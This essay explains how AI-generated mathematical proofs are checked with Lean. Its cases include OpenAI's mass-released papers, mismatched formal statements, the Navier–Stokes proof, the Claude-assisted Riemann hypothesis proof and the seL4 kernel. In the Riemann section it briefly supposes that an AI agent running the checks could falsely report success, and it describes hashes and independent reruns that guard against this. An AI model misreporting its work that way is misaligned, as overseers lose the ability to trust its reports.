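An unreleased model produced the results. On average, each took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

Sources count the results differently. OpenAI sorted the papers into 372 groups and had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, treat each group as one open problem and report that OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63% of them and solved special cases of another 27%. Quanta Magazine counted 377 claimed proofs. If we use 372, the model had at least partial success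 with about 9% of the problems it tried.

A novice lacks most of the usual evidence about the author. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, points out in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that each paper names its author only as "OpenAI". Many of the papers are also hard for experts to judge. Mihalis Dafermos, who studies the mathematics of black holes, told Quanta Magazine that he couldn't point to a specific flaw in several papers in his field, because they were too vague to count as proofs.

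So a lot depends on the Lean code. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had promised to add more code, and in November Kevin Buzzard wrote on his blog, Xena, that about 45% of the papers had some Lean code.

OpenAI withdrew three papers in algebraic geometry because of a misplaced minus sign, and repaired 14 others. None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code. A kernel would catch a sign error in a formal proof, but three withdrawals without code are only weak evidence that the papers with code are more reliable, because more than half the papers had no code and the three withdrawals seem to have had a single cause.

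More importantly, Buzzard found that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, paper 194 claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4, which isn't the conjecture, though Buzzard calls it an impressive achievement. On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) suggests that the code for a paper on the homotopy hypothesis has the same problem.

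OpenAI never claimed otherwise. It said that it was sharing formalizations of "many of the proofs", and Buzzard's impression is that it published while some were unfinished. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which covered an earlier set of results, said that the company helped to formalize the proofs and took responsibility for their correctness, but the October announcement didn't repeat this. Readers can still easily take "this paper comes with Lean code" to mean that Lean has checked everything in the paper. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) describes the same gap in December, when OpenAI posted six papers on four-dimensional spheres with a Lean proof of only one counterexample.

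### Buzzard's four questions

Buzzard recommends asking four questions about any Lean proof written by AI before concluding that the theorem is correct:

| Question | How to answer it |
| --- | --- |
| Does the formal statement match the claim? | Someone who knows Lean and the subject reads the statement and its definitions |
| Does the code compile? | Someone with a powerful enough computer compiles it in a sandbox |
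| Does the code prove that statement? | Comparator checks the proof against a trusted copy of the statement |
| Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean? | Independent or verified checkers repeat the check |

Buzzard couldn't at first answer even the second question, which sounds trivial, when Anthropic asked him to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He put the code in a sandbox, since AI-written code could in theory delete his files, and his machine soon ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't say anything about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Few novices could run this test themselves, but they don't have to rely on the prover, because anyone with a large enough machine can repeat it.

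Code can compile without proving the theorem it seems to be about. The simplest case is a file that defines a statement and never proves it. In a 2023 discussion among Lean users, Buzzard told someone who had announced a Lean proof of Goldbach's conjecture that they had proved, or possibly only stated, something else. A file can also contain contradictory assumptions, from which any theorem follows. Rute mentions this as one of the simpler ways to make a bad proof look believable.

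Comparator catches these tricks by comparing two files. According to Lean's documentation, the user puts the theorem in a "challenge" file, with a placeholder for the proof, and the prover's work goes in a "solution" file. Comparator then checks that the solution proves the same statement as the challenge. An extra assumption would change the statement, so comparator would reject the proof.

But the result covers only the statement in the challenge file. In OpenAI's repository, the challenge file for paper 194 contains the corollary instead of Lech's conjecture. Someone who ran comparator with that file could get a correct "yes" that doesn't show the conjecture was proved. A novice therefore needs someone other than the prover to have written or read the challenge file.

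When Buzzard wrote his post, people had not yet answered all four questions for many of the papers, but he had no reason to think any of the tests would fail.

### Two statements that look right

Buzzard gives an example of a formal statement that resembles Fermat's Last Theorem:

For all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, so the statement fails when a, b and c are 0 and n is 3, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. We could repair it by requiring a, b and c to be positive. Lean accepts the definition even though the statement is false, because a statement doesn't have to be true to be well formed.

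This mistake could lead to a false announcement that Fermat's Last Theorem has been disproved. An AI system told to prove or disprove the statement would quickly find the zeros, and the kernel would correctly accept them as a counterexample. The mistake can't lead to a false announcement of a proof, because the statement as written is false, and nobody can prove a false statement in Lean without exploiting a bug.

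The opposite mistake is more dangerous for someone who relies on proofs. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately misstated Goldbach's conjecture as follows:

For every even number n ≥ 6, there are odd primes p and q such that (p + q) − n = 0.

In ordinary arithmetic, this means that p + q = n. But Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so subtraction stops at 0. For example, 6 − 20 is 0. This means that p = q = 3 works for every n:

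- If n = 6, then (3 + 3) − 6 = 0, which is correct.
- If n = 20, then (3 + 3) − 20 = 0 in Lean, although 3 + 3 isn't 20.

The statement requires only that p + q is at most n, which is trivial. Karazoupis submitted the proof to an online version of comparator, where it correctly passed all six of the tool's kernel checks, since the statement is true as written. Karazoupis then tested the answer 3 + 3 on 999,998 even numbers with ordinary subtraction, and it was correct only for 6.

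A novice who can't read Lean could still have caught this by asking for the two primes that add up to 20. This kind of test is easy when a theorem states that specific numbers exist, but many theorems don't.

### Statements thousands of lines long

Buzzard says any mathematician who knows Lean could read his version of Fermat's Last Theorem and see that it is wrong. Some research results have formal statements that are almost as easy to read. One of the strongest results in the October release limits how unevenly the prime numbers can be spread, and its formal statement is nine lines long. The statement uses Mathlib's own definition of the function involved, so Leech and colleagues think there is little room for rigging.

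Mathlib has over 100,000 definitions, according to Hales, but much current research needs definitions it lacks. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, requires more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib only to define the objects the conjecture is about.

Buzzard's other example is the classification of finite simple groups. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of it in 2026. The file with the formal statement draws on over 250,000 lines of AI-written code, and about 5,600 of these contain the definitions that determine what the theorem means. That is much less to read than the roughly 10,000 pages of the original proof, but much more than the roughly 230 lines behind Gonthier's four-color theorem. The 5,600 lines include definitions of the sporadic groups, which belong to none of the regular families. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have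 checked those definitions carefully.

He thinks by far the strongest evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system proved it. The theorem is that every finite simple group is on a certain list. If the definition of a sporadic group were wrong, the list would probably leave out a real group, so the theorem would be false and Axiom could not have proved it. This argument works for mistakes that make a statement false, as in Buzzard's Fermat example, but not for mistakes that make it easier to prove, as in Karazoupis's Goldbach example. If a definition were so loose that it covered groups it shouldn't, the theorem would be easier to prove, and the proof wouldn't expose the mistake.

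### The Navier–Stokes mismatch

Even when the formal statement is right, the formal proof may not follow the argument that people read. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Its AI agents had found a smooth flow, pushed by a smooth outside force, that breaks down after a finite time. The written proof is 166 pages long, according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026). The agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, and translating the result into Lean took another 17.

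Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the two versions and found that they differ. They first show how this can happen with a small example. Suppose someone argues that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, because it equals (x − 1)(x + 1)². The conclusion is true, but the factorization is wrong, since at x = 0 the first expression is 1 and the second is −1. When the researchers asked GPT-6 Astra Ultra to write this argument as a Lean proof, it used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. This gave the theorem a valid formal proof but left the error in the written argument.

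One of the Navier–Stokes mismatches is in Lemma 8.6 of the written proof. The lemma is about a function φ that solves the equation Nφ = F. Here F is a known smooth function of two variables, and N measures how fast φ changes in one fixed direction. The lemma limits the size of φ and its derivatives up to order m:

- In the written proof, the limit is a constant times the size of F and its derivatives up to order m + 4.
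- In the Lean proof, the limit is a constant times the size of F and its derivatives up to order m + 5.

The Lean version is weaker because it needs bounds on one more derivative of F. Both versions split F into waves, each with a frequency k. If the derivatives of F are bounded up to order s, the wave with frequency k has size at most about 1/|k|ˢ. Solving for φ can multiply this by |k|, and taking m derivatives can multiply it by |k|ᵐ. So if s = m + 4, each wave adds at most about 1/|k|³. In two dimensions, the number of waves with |k| close to r is proportional to r, so together they add at most about r × 1/r³ = 1/r². The sum of 1/r² over all r is finite, so m + 4 derivatives are enough, as the written proof claims. The Lean version requires m + 5, which makes the terms 1/r³, and their sum is also finite. The written lemma therefore appears to be correct, but the Lean lemma does not establish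 it.

The other mismatch is in a step toward proving that two solutions must be identical. Both proofs bound a quantity that depends on the fluid's pressure. The written proof's bound depends on the size of the difference between the two flows. The Lean proof's bound also depends on how sharply that difference changes from place to place, which makes the two bounds hard to compare. The written proof relies on a theorem from an earlier publication, while the Lean proof combines an easier special case with another inequality.

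None of this casts doubt on the theorem. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows it is correct, but make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. In their post *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) also see little doubt that the solution is correct, though they call the written proof "mostly incomprehensible". They add that many of the written proofs in the October release diverge from the formal ones.

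The mismatches matter to people who want to use the written argument. A mathematician who cites Lemma 8.6 in another paper can't appeal to Lean for the version with m + 4. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that written proofs like this one need the same peer review as any other, which seems right. But they go too far when they say that a correct formal proof gives no information about whether the written one is correct. If the theorem were false, the written proof would have to contain an error, and the Lean proof shows that the theorem is true. This falls far short of showing that the written proof is sound, since Kempe's argument for the four-color theorem also had a true conclusion but contained a serious gap.

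### The limits of translation by AI

Autoformalization is the use of AI to translate ordinary mathematics into a proof assistant's language. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* distinguishes translating a statement from finding a formal proof of it. Lean catches mistakes in the proof, but it catches a mistranslated statement only if that statement happens to be unprovable.

A project at Meta shows how serious this problem can be. In May 2026, according to Hales, it autoformalized a large part of 26 mathematics textbooks. Bastounis and colleagues quote several Lean users who looked at the results. For one book, Meta had reported success with 56% of the target statements, but Jack McCarthy couldn't find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that the successes in an algebraic geometry book were exactly the results that Mathlib already contained. Meta had relied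 mostly on other AI systems to check whether the translations were faithful.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that the problem has no complete solution. Suppose a textbook defines n as the smallest number for which some equation has no solution, then calculates with n. If the equation always has a solution, as x + y = n does with x = n and y = 0, there is no such n and the calculation is meaningless. But Lean's operation for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers gives 0 if the set is empty, so a careless translation would set n to 0, and Lean would accept the calculation.

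A faithful translator would have to notice that n doesn't exist. Bastounis and colleagues show that no program can do this for every equation, even if it could solve the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop. This result is about all possible texts, so we can't infer from it how often AI will mistranslate ordinary papers. Human translators face the same difficulty, but both they and AI systems can avoid some of it by stating that the calculation assumes n exists.

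Some evidence suggests that AI can help find mismatches. When Bastounis and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra Ultra that they were worried about the two steps in the Navier–Stokes proof, it described each discrepancy in just over three minutes. But they had told it where to look, and they say confirming the examples by hand took careful and very time-consuming work.

For now, people have to compare the checked statement with the claim. Johan Commelin, who directs an organization that maintains Mathlib, told Quanta Magazine that this can't happen automatically and "needs human experts to read the Lean code". Friedman says in Proofs and Prompts that he believes results verified in Lean, but that this is "basically an appeal to authority". Someone who can't read the statement does have to rely on authority, but that authority no longer has to be the prover. Readers with no stake in the result can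 check the statement separately, and if two of them disagree, they can point to the line they disagree about.

Nobody knows how reliably experts would catch a subtle mistake in a long statement. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* offers a bet on this. Its authors win if, within a year, someone publishes a flawed AI-written proof that passes comparator and survives at least 48 hours of attention from two or more experienced Lean programmers. The flaw could be a misstatement or a bug. Karazoupis's version of Goldbach's conjecture would hardly last that long, because the whole statement fits on one line, but a similar mistake in the 5,600 lines of definitions for the finite simple groups might.

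## The Riemann hypothesis: certified before it was understood

Unlike the theorem about finite simple groups, the Riemann hypothesis can be stated formally in one line, and experts had vetted that line well before anyone had a proof. Levent Alpöge released the first proof, which is about 17 million lines long, in November 2026 after working on it with Claude. The maintainers of Lean and Mathlib certified it within a day, though nobody could yet explain why the hypothesis is true.

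### The hypothesis in one line

Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It is about the zeta function, which for any s above 1 is the sum

ζ(s) = 1/1ˢ + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

At s = 2, the sum is π²/6, or about 1.645. *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026) explains how Euler connected the sum to the primes. If we multiply 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/4ˢ + … by 1 + 1/3ˢ + 1/9ˢ + …, each number built only from 2s and 3s appears exactly once. Including a similar factor for every prime gives the whole sum, because every whole number is a product of primes in only one way.

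Riemann extended the function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part and so correspond to points on a plane. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2.

The zeros determine how irregularly the primes are spread. A standard formula predicts 78,628 primes below one million, 130 more than the actual 78,498. Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that if the hypothesis is true, the formula's error for any x from 2,657 up is less than √x ln x/(8π), which is about 550 when x is one million.

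Mathlib's definition of the hypothesis is a single line of code, which Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces. Its parts, in order, are:

| Code | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| `def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=` | "RiemannHypothesis" is the name of the following proposition |
| `∀ (s : ℂ)` | For every (∀) complex number (ℂ) s |
| `(_ : riemannZeta s = 0)` | if the zeta function is zero at s |
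| `(_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1))` | and there is no (¬∃) natural number (ℕ) n for which s is −2(n + 1) |
| `(_ : s ≠ 1),` | and s is not 1 |
| `s.re = 1 / 2` | then the real part of s is 1/2 |

The underscores stand for assumptions that don't need names. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so the definition uses n + 1 to begin the list of excluded zeros at −2. Dividing 1 by 2 in Lean's natural numbers gives 0, but the real part of s is a real number, so 1/2 here means one half. The zeta function has no value at s = 1 in ordinary mathematics, but Lean requires one, so Mathlib assigns it a value and the definition excludes that point.

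A reader can check that `riemannZeta` is the right function without working through its definition. Only one function equals the sum above whenever the real part of s is greater than 1 and is differentiable everywhere except at s = 1, and Mathlib contains proofs that `riemannZeta` has both properties.

*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that added this theory to Mathlib, along with the formal statement of the hypothesis. The project also proved Dirichlet's theorem, which implies that infinitely many primes end in 7. A badly wrong definition would probably have hindered that proof. The formal statement is at least a year and a half older than the proof of the hypothesis, so Alpöge and Claude couldn't have chosen a wording that was easier to prove.

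### Seventeen million lines and no paper

Alpöge released the proof on November 20, 2026, as 175,187 files of Lean code. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, an article on the Chinese news site Ifeng, that the code is seven times the size of Mathlib and that only one file contains comments. The proof also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function and describe primes of particular kinds, such as those ending in 7.

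There was no paper. Alpöge wrote that the document he had ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that it would be inappropriate to post something so huge and unreadable. He later said the number was a joke. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the real length at 60,000 pages.

According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the announcement's timeline runs from October 6, when OpenAI published a related argument, to November 16. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarizes a Quanta Magazine post reporting that the proof, unlike most of OpenAI's October results, came from months of work in which Alpöge guided Claude with his own expertise.

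A novice had good reasons to doubt the claim that day. Many people had announced proofs of the hypothesis before, and all of them had failed. Mowshowitz quotes a remark that, a week earlier, forecasters still expected a solution around 2035. Alpöge also works for Anthropic, which sells access to Claude. With an ordinary proof, these would have been reasons to wait until experts had read it, and they might never have finished reading 17 million lines.

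### What the checkers established

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, compiled the code and posted results the same day. The main ones were:

| Check | Result | Problem it would reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compile all 175,187 modules | No errors | Missing or broken code |
| List the axioms behind the theorems | Only Lean's three standard axioms | Gaps and extra assumptions |
| Compare 8,322 Mathlib files with the official copies | Identical, byte for byte | A tampered definition of the zeta function |
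| Replay every module through Lean's kernel | All accepted | A proof that had bypassed the kernel |
| Check the exported proof with nanoda | Accepted in about 28 minutes | A kernel bug that nanoda doesn't share |
| Check the exported proof with con-leche | Accepted in under four minutes | A flaw in the kernel's algorithm |
| Compare the theorems with trusted statements | All five match | A proof of something else |

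One of the three axioms treats propositions that imply each other as equal, another lets a proof pick a member of any nonempty collection, and the last lets it treat related objects as equal. Mathematicians use all three routinely. If Alpöge had left a gap in the proof, a fourth axiom would have appeared on the list, because Lean's placeholder for a missing proof counts as an axiom.

The exported proof contains only definitions, theorems and proofs. It has nearly 1.5 million items and takes up 7.7 GB compressed, or about 62 GB unpacked. Because the export doesn't run any code, malicious code in Alpöge's files couldn't have interfered with the programs that checked the export.

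The Lean community, not Alpöge, wrote the challenge file for comparing the statements. It imports only Mathlib, so Alpöge's code can't change what it means. Besides the Riemann hypothesis, the file has four statements, including the one about Dirichlet L-functions. According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, a map of the code, Alpöge's file of definitions introduces these four. They need more careful reading than the Riemann hypothesis because Mathlib's reviewers hadn't already approved them.

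A few checks failed to finish at first. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that come with Lean couldn't check the proof because they didn't support one of its data types, so Sutherland used a newer version of con-leche that supports it. Lean4lean stopped before finishing five modules that needed long calculations, and accepted them once Sutherland raised its limit. These failures aren't evidence against the proof, because the checkers stopped without finding an error. Extending a checker could introduce a bug, though, so it helps that nanoda had accepted the whole export two hours before the newer con-leche did.

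That evening, two of the slowest checks were still running. By the next afternoon, comparator had matched the statements and Lean's official kernel had accepted the export. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that both the statement and the proof were correct, using Buzzard's four questions as its criteria.

### Repeating the checks

Anyone who doubts this can download the exported proof and the file of trusted statements. Sutherland estimates that running comparator on them takes about 100 GB of memory and 70 GB of disk space. Con-leche needs about half as much memory, and its four-minute run was on a machine running 64 threads at once. Most people don't own such a machine but can rent one.

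The checks became much easier on November 25, when Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines. Jay reports that the original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful Amazon server, while the new one takes an hour or two on a machine with 12 cores and 24 GB of memory. Many home computers can compile it.

Claude took part in almost every stage of this process. It helped find the proof, and it wrote con-leche under Breitner's supervision. Sutherland also ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A faulty or dishonest agent could report a successful check that never took place, and someone who reads only the results can't rule this out.

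Sutherland's page guards against this by giving a hash for each export, a 64-character code that a standard formula calculates from the file's contents. Changing a single character of the file almost certainly gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows how to make two different files with the same hash. Anyone can calculate a file's hash with one command.

The hash shows that people are checking the same proof, not that the proof is correct. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same export, so Sutherland's file came from that code and Claude Code hadn't swapped it for something else. A skeptic can download the file, compare the hash and run nanoda instead of relying on Sutherland's report. If nanoda rejected the file, anyone with a big enough computer could check that same file to find out whether Sutherland or the skeptic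 was right.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all four of his checks succeeded. But he and Sutherland both used Claude Code, so a flaw that made it report false successes could have misled them both. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than two reports from people who typed the commands themselves. Rubinstein published his scripts, so others can run them without Claude. Jay also mentions a community project that checked the proof with programs in three languages. All these reports could be wrong only through an implausible coincidence or a conspiracy of dozens of people.

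### What people understand so far

On the day of the announcement, Tao (2026) listed three new results from most to least "digested" in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge was involved in all three, and each has a Lean proof. The first, about a simplified model of fluid flow, also has a human-readable proof. The second is about the Navier–Stokes equations without an outside force. Tao describes its paper as technically readable and its strategy as broadly clear, but says the paper needs more work to become a properly written proof. The Riemann proof came last because it existed only in Lean.

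Alpöge doesn't claim to understand all of the proof. He supplied the setting and some early ideas, and says that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. He admits he has little mastery of one of the main subjects, and says his description of the parts where Claude is the expert loosely paraphrases an AI summary that might make no sense. He expects much shorter arguments to follow, and regards the Lean proof as only a step.

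We can describe the general plan, though. Bartosz Naskręcki's guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides it into three parts:

1. The proof puts a ceiling on certain sums over primes. For arbitrarily large x, it finds long stretches where the sums never rise much above √x.
2. A zero with a real part of 0.6, say, would make such sums swing up and down by an amount that grows like x⁰·⁶. These swings would eventually break through the ceiling, so no such zero exists. The same goes for any real part above 1/2.
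3. Riemann found a symmetry that pairs each zero s, other than those at −2, −4 and so on, with another at 1 − s. A zero with a real part of 0.4 would have a partner at 0.6, which step 2 has excluded. So all these zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2.

Steps 2 and 3 use well-understood methods. Nearly all the difficulty is in step 1, which adapts Sergei Stepanov's argument for a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Torres cites number theorist Filippo Nuccio's comment that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Much of that was not in Mathlib, so Claude had to formalize it first. According to Jay, 6.6% of the original code is the final argument, and the rest builds the tools for it.

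People began trying to explain the proof immediately. Rubinstein, working with Claude and two other AI systems, posted a 164-page guide the day after the announcement and expanded it to 265 pages a day later. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) also lists a 73-page account by Jimmie Adriazola, who had Claude draft it and states which steps it takes on trust. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theater on December 1 to hear Thorne talk about the proof.

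These explanations are still incomplete in the same place. Rubinstein's guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from a ceiling like the one in step 1, but it gets the ceiling from thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation that also leaves out the proof of the main arithmetic bound. So in early December people could read why a ceiling would prove the Riemann hypothesis, but they still depended on the Lean code to show that the ceiling exists. McBurnett quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

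Sernau's version should help. An earlier attempt to shorten the code automatically, by deleting anything the theorems didn't use, could remove only about 8%, and the result never compiled. Sernau and his colleagues rewrote the argument instead. Besides the 76,000-line version, they released one of about 300,000 lines with documentation for human readers.

### What a proof is for

Some mathematicians and philosophers think certifying a theorem this way misses the point of proving it. In 1994 William Thurston wrote that mathematicians want understanding rather than a collection of answers. Weatherall and Wolfson quote his comparison with people new to computers, who might print a table of the first 10,000 primes and then discover that they didn't really want it. Thurston thought the controversy over the four-color theorem came mostly from people's desire for a proof they could understand, rather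 than from doubt about the theorem.

Weatherall and Wolfson think that a correct proof is worth little to mathematicians unless it helps them understand why the theorem holds. They cite the philosopher Yehuda Rav, who imagined an oracle that could determine whether any mathematical statement is true. Rav thought it would ruin mathematics, because people invent new concepts and methods while searching for proofs. One of Weatherall and Wolfson's examples of a fruitful mistake is Henri Poincaré's false claim about three-dimensional shapes. Finding the error led him to the Poincaré conjecture. Work that grew out of the conjecture earned four Fields Medals, one of which the winner declined.

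Alpöge's proof contains methods that others can extract, whereas an oracle would give only a yes or a no. Within ten days of the announcement, the company Axiom had extended these methods to other number systems, though McBurnett notes that Axiom's result still assumes three published theorems. Mathematicians came to accept the new techniques in the Riemann proof through formalization. Weatherall and Wolfson wrote in 2024 that mathematicians don't certify new techniques this way, which was a fair description then but no longer holds.

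The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, whose ideas people can grasp and use. Logical proofs used to be intelligible too, because nobody could write a very complicated one without understanding the main ideas. AI can now produce logical proofs that nobody understands, which in De Toffoli and Duede's terms give an answer but not a solution.

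In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede add that mathematicians value proofs because they give reasons for belief that don't depend on testimony, much as Easwaran does. The Lean proof does rather well by this standard, since someone who runs nanoda doesn't have to take Alpöge's word for anything, whereas a mathematician who uses the classification of finite simple groups must trust many colleagues. But it lacks ideas that people can readily share, and De Toffoli and Duede are right that this is a serious loss to mathematicians.

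Tanswell and Berg go further in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, arguing that proofs by language models can never provide properly mathematical justification, however reliable the models become, and that checking by computer doesn't fix this. One of their reasons is that a model may not have settled on the same concepts as human mathematicians. This is a good reason to distrust a model that writes its own formal statement. But people wrote Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis, and if Claude had misunderstood a concept in the other 17 million lines, either the kernel would have rejected the proof or the mistake wouldn't have affected the proof's validity.

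Tanswell and Berg also discuss Tymoczko's idea that a person must be able to survey a proof, but acknowledge that many accepted proofs fail this test. The original proof of the Riemann hypothesis fails it too, but that is no reason to doubt the theorem.

Few mathematicians are content with the certificate alone. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected the proof to stand, because a Lean certificate is the strongest check available, but thought distilling its ideas would take years. People who only want to use the theorem don't have to wait for that. Mathematicians had already proved many results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then …", and the certificate made their conclusions theorems without anyone having to understand the proof.

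One of these results affects the Miller–Rabin test, Easwaran's example of an argument that doesn't transfer because readers can't tell whether the author chose the test numbers at random. Eric Bach showed in 1990 that if the generalized hypothesis is true, every odd composite n has a witness no larger than 2(ln n)², which is about 106,000 for a number of 100 digits. If the author tests every number up to that limit and finds no witness, n is prime, and readers can repeat the calculations without trusting that anything was chosen at random. Mathematicians already had other ways of proving that a number is prime, so they didn't depend on this one. But Bach's argument requires only that the hypothesis be true, so it would work equally well if nobody ever understood the proof of the hypothesis.

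Understanding without a complete proof can also cause problems. De Toffoli and Duede recall that in 1993 Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn complained about one of Thurston's theorems. Thurston had announced a major insight without a complete proof, which they said could become a "roadblock rather than an inspiration". Other mathematicians couldn't safely build on the theorem and would get little credit for filling in the details. Thurston's 1994 essay was partly a reply to them. The Riemann proof leaves mathematicians in a better position, since they can build on its result now and work out the explanation later.

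If AI can supply proofs, mathematicians may need to reward other things. Grant Sanderson, who makes popular mathematics videos, points out that proofs have served as a proxy for human understanding, which fails once a machine can produce a proof that nobody understands. In *If math is more than proof* (2026), he suggests giving original explanations the kind of academic credit that new proofs have had. McBurnett quotes Tao's similar view that mathematicians should put less emphasis on being first to prove something and more on exposition and finding the right proof. This would probably be good for mathematics, but it would make mathematicians harder for outsiders to judge, because a novice can check a proof by running a program but has to ask an expert whether an explanation is good.

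## The seL4 operating-system kernel: proof applied to a working system

Proof assistants can check proofs about programs as well as proofs about numbers. A running program, unlike a theorem about prime numbers, depends on a machine that can break. But programs are written in languages with exact rules, so people can state and prove theorems about what a program does. The best-known program verified this way is seL4, an operating-system kernel that a team in Sydney proved correct in 2009.

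An operating system's kernel has unlimited access to the hardware and keeps programs from interfering with each other. As Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) point out in *seL4*, any fault in it can undermine the rest of the system. It is unrelated to a proof assistant's kernel, although both are small parts on which everything else depends.

### What the team proved

seL4 has 8,700 lines of code in the programming language C and another 600 in assembly language, which is closer to the processor's own instructions. The team wrote a specification in Isabelle, Paulson's proof assistant, that describes the result of every request a program can make. They then proved that the C code follows it.

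The specification leaves some choices open. For example, when the processor is free, the specification allows seL4 to run any program that is ready, whereas the C code picks one by priority. The theorem is that the C code can do only what the specification allows.

As a small example of such a proof, suppose the specification describes a set of waiting jobs, which the code stores as a list. The set and the list match if they contain exactly the same jobs. Adding job 7 turns the set {3, 5} into {3, 5, 7}. The code puts 7 at the front of the list, turning (3, 5) into (7, 3, 5), so the two still match. If they match when the machine starts, and every operation preserves the match, they will match however long the machine runs. Testing could cover only some of the possible sequences of operations.

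The proof allows for any action that programs running on seL4 can take, so it covers hostile programs as well as faulty ones. It also shows that, if its assumptions hold, seL4 never crashes or gets stuck in an endless loop.

Trying to prove the C code correct uncovered 144 defects, in addition to 16 already found through student projects and an adaptation to another processor. Most were simple, but many could have crashed seL4 or made it insecure. In one case, the hardware used the number 255 to mean that no device needed attention, but a line of code checked for 0. According to slides from NICTA (2009), the research institute behind the project, there were also about 150 bugs in the design and 150 in the specification.

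A compiler translates seL4's C code into the machine instructions that the processor runs, and a faulty compiler can turn correct code into an incorrect program. For some versions of seL4, the team later used automatic tools to prove that the machine instructions correctly implement the C code. Other proofs show that the specification prevents programs from reading or changing each other's data without permission.

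Designing and writing seL4 took 2.2 person-years, while the proof took about 20, including 9 for tools that other projects could reuse. The proof was 200,000 lines long, or 23 lines for each line of C. One new feature affected less than 5% of the code, but verifying the kernel again took about a person-year. Still, NICTA put the project's cost at $6 million, compared with $87 million for a demanding security certification at the industry's usual rate of $10,000 per line. Klein and colleagues say that the certification would provide far less assurance.

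### What the proof assumes

The trusted base for a theorem about whole numbers includes hardware only because a computer checks the proof. seL4 also needs working hardware after the check is over, every time someone uses it. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the main assumptions:

| Assumption | How it could fail |
| --- | --- |
| The assembly code is correct (about 340 lines in the Arm version) | It restores the wrong data when a program resumes |
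| About 1,200 lines of startup code do their job | seL4 starts in a state that the proof doesn't cover |
| The hardware behaves as the model predicts | A chip is faulty, or a cosmic ray changes the memory |
| Other devices don't write to the wrong part of memory | A badly controlled network card overwrites seL4 |
| Secrets can leak only through channels in the model | An attacker learns a secret by timing the machine |

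The last assumption matters only for the proof about secrecy, and the seL4 developers know it is false, because the model leaves out timing. A proof about such a model could not have ruled out Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks researchers disclosed in 2018 that read secrets from ordinary processors by measuring small differences in speed.

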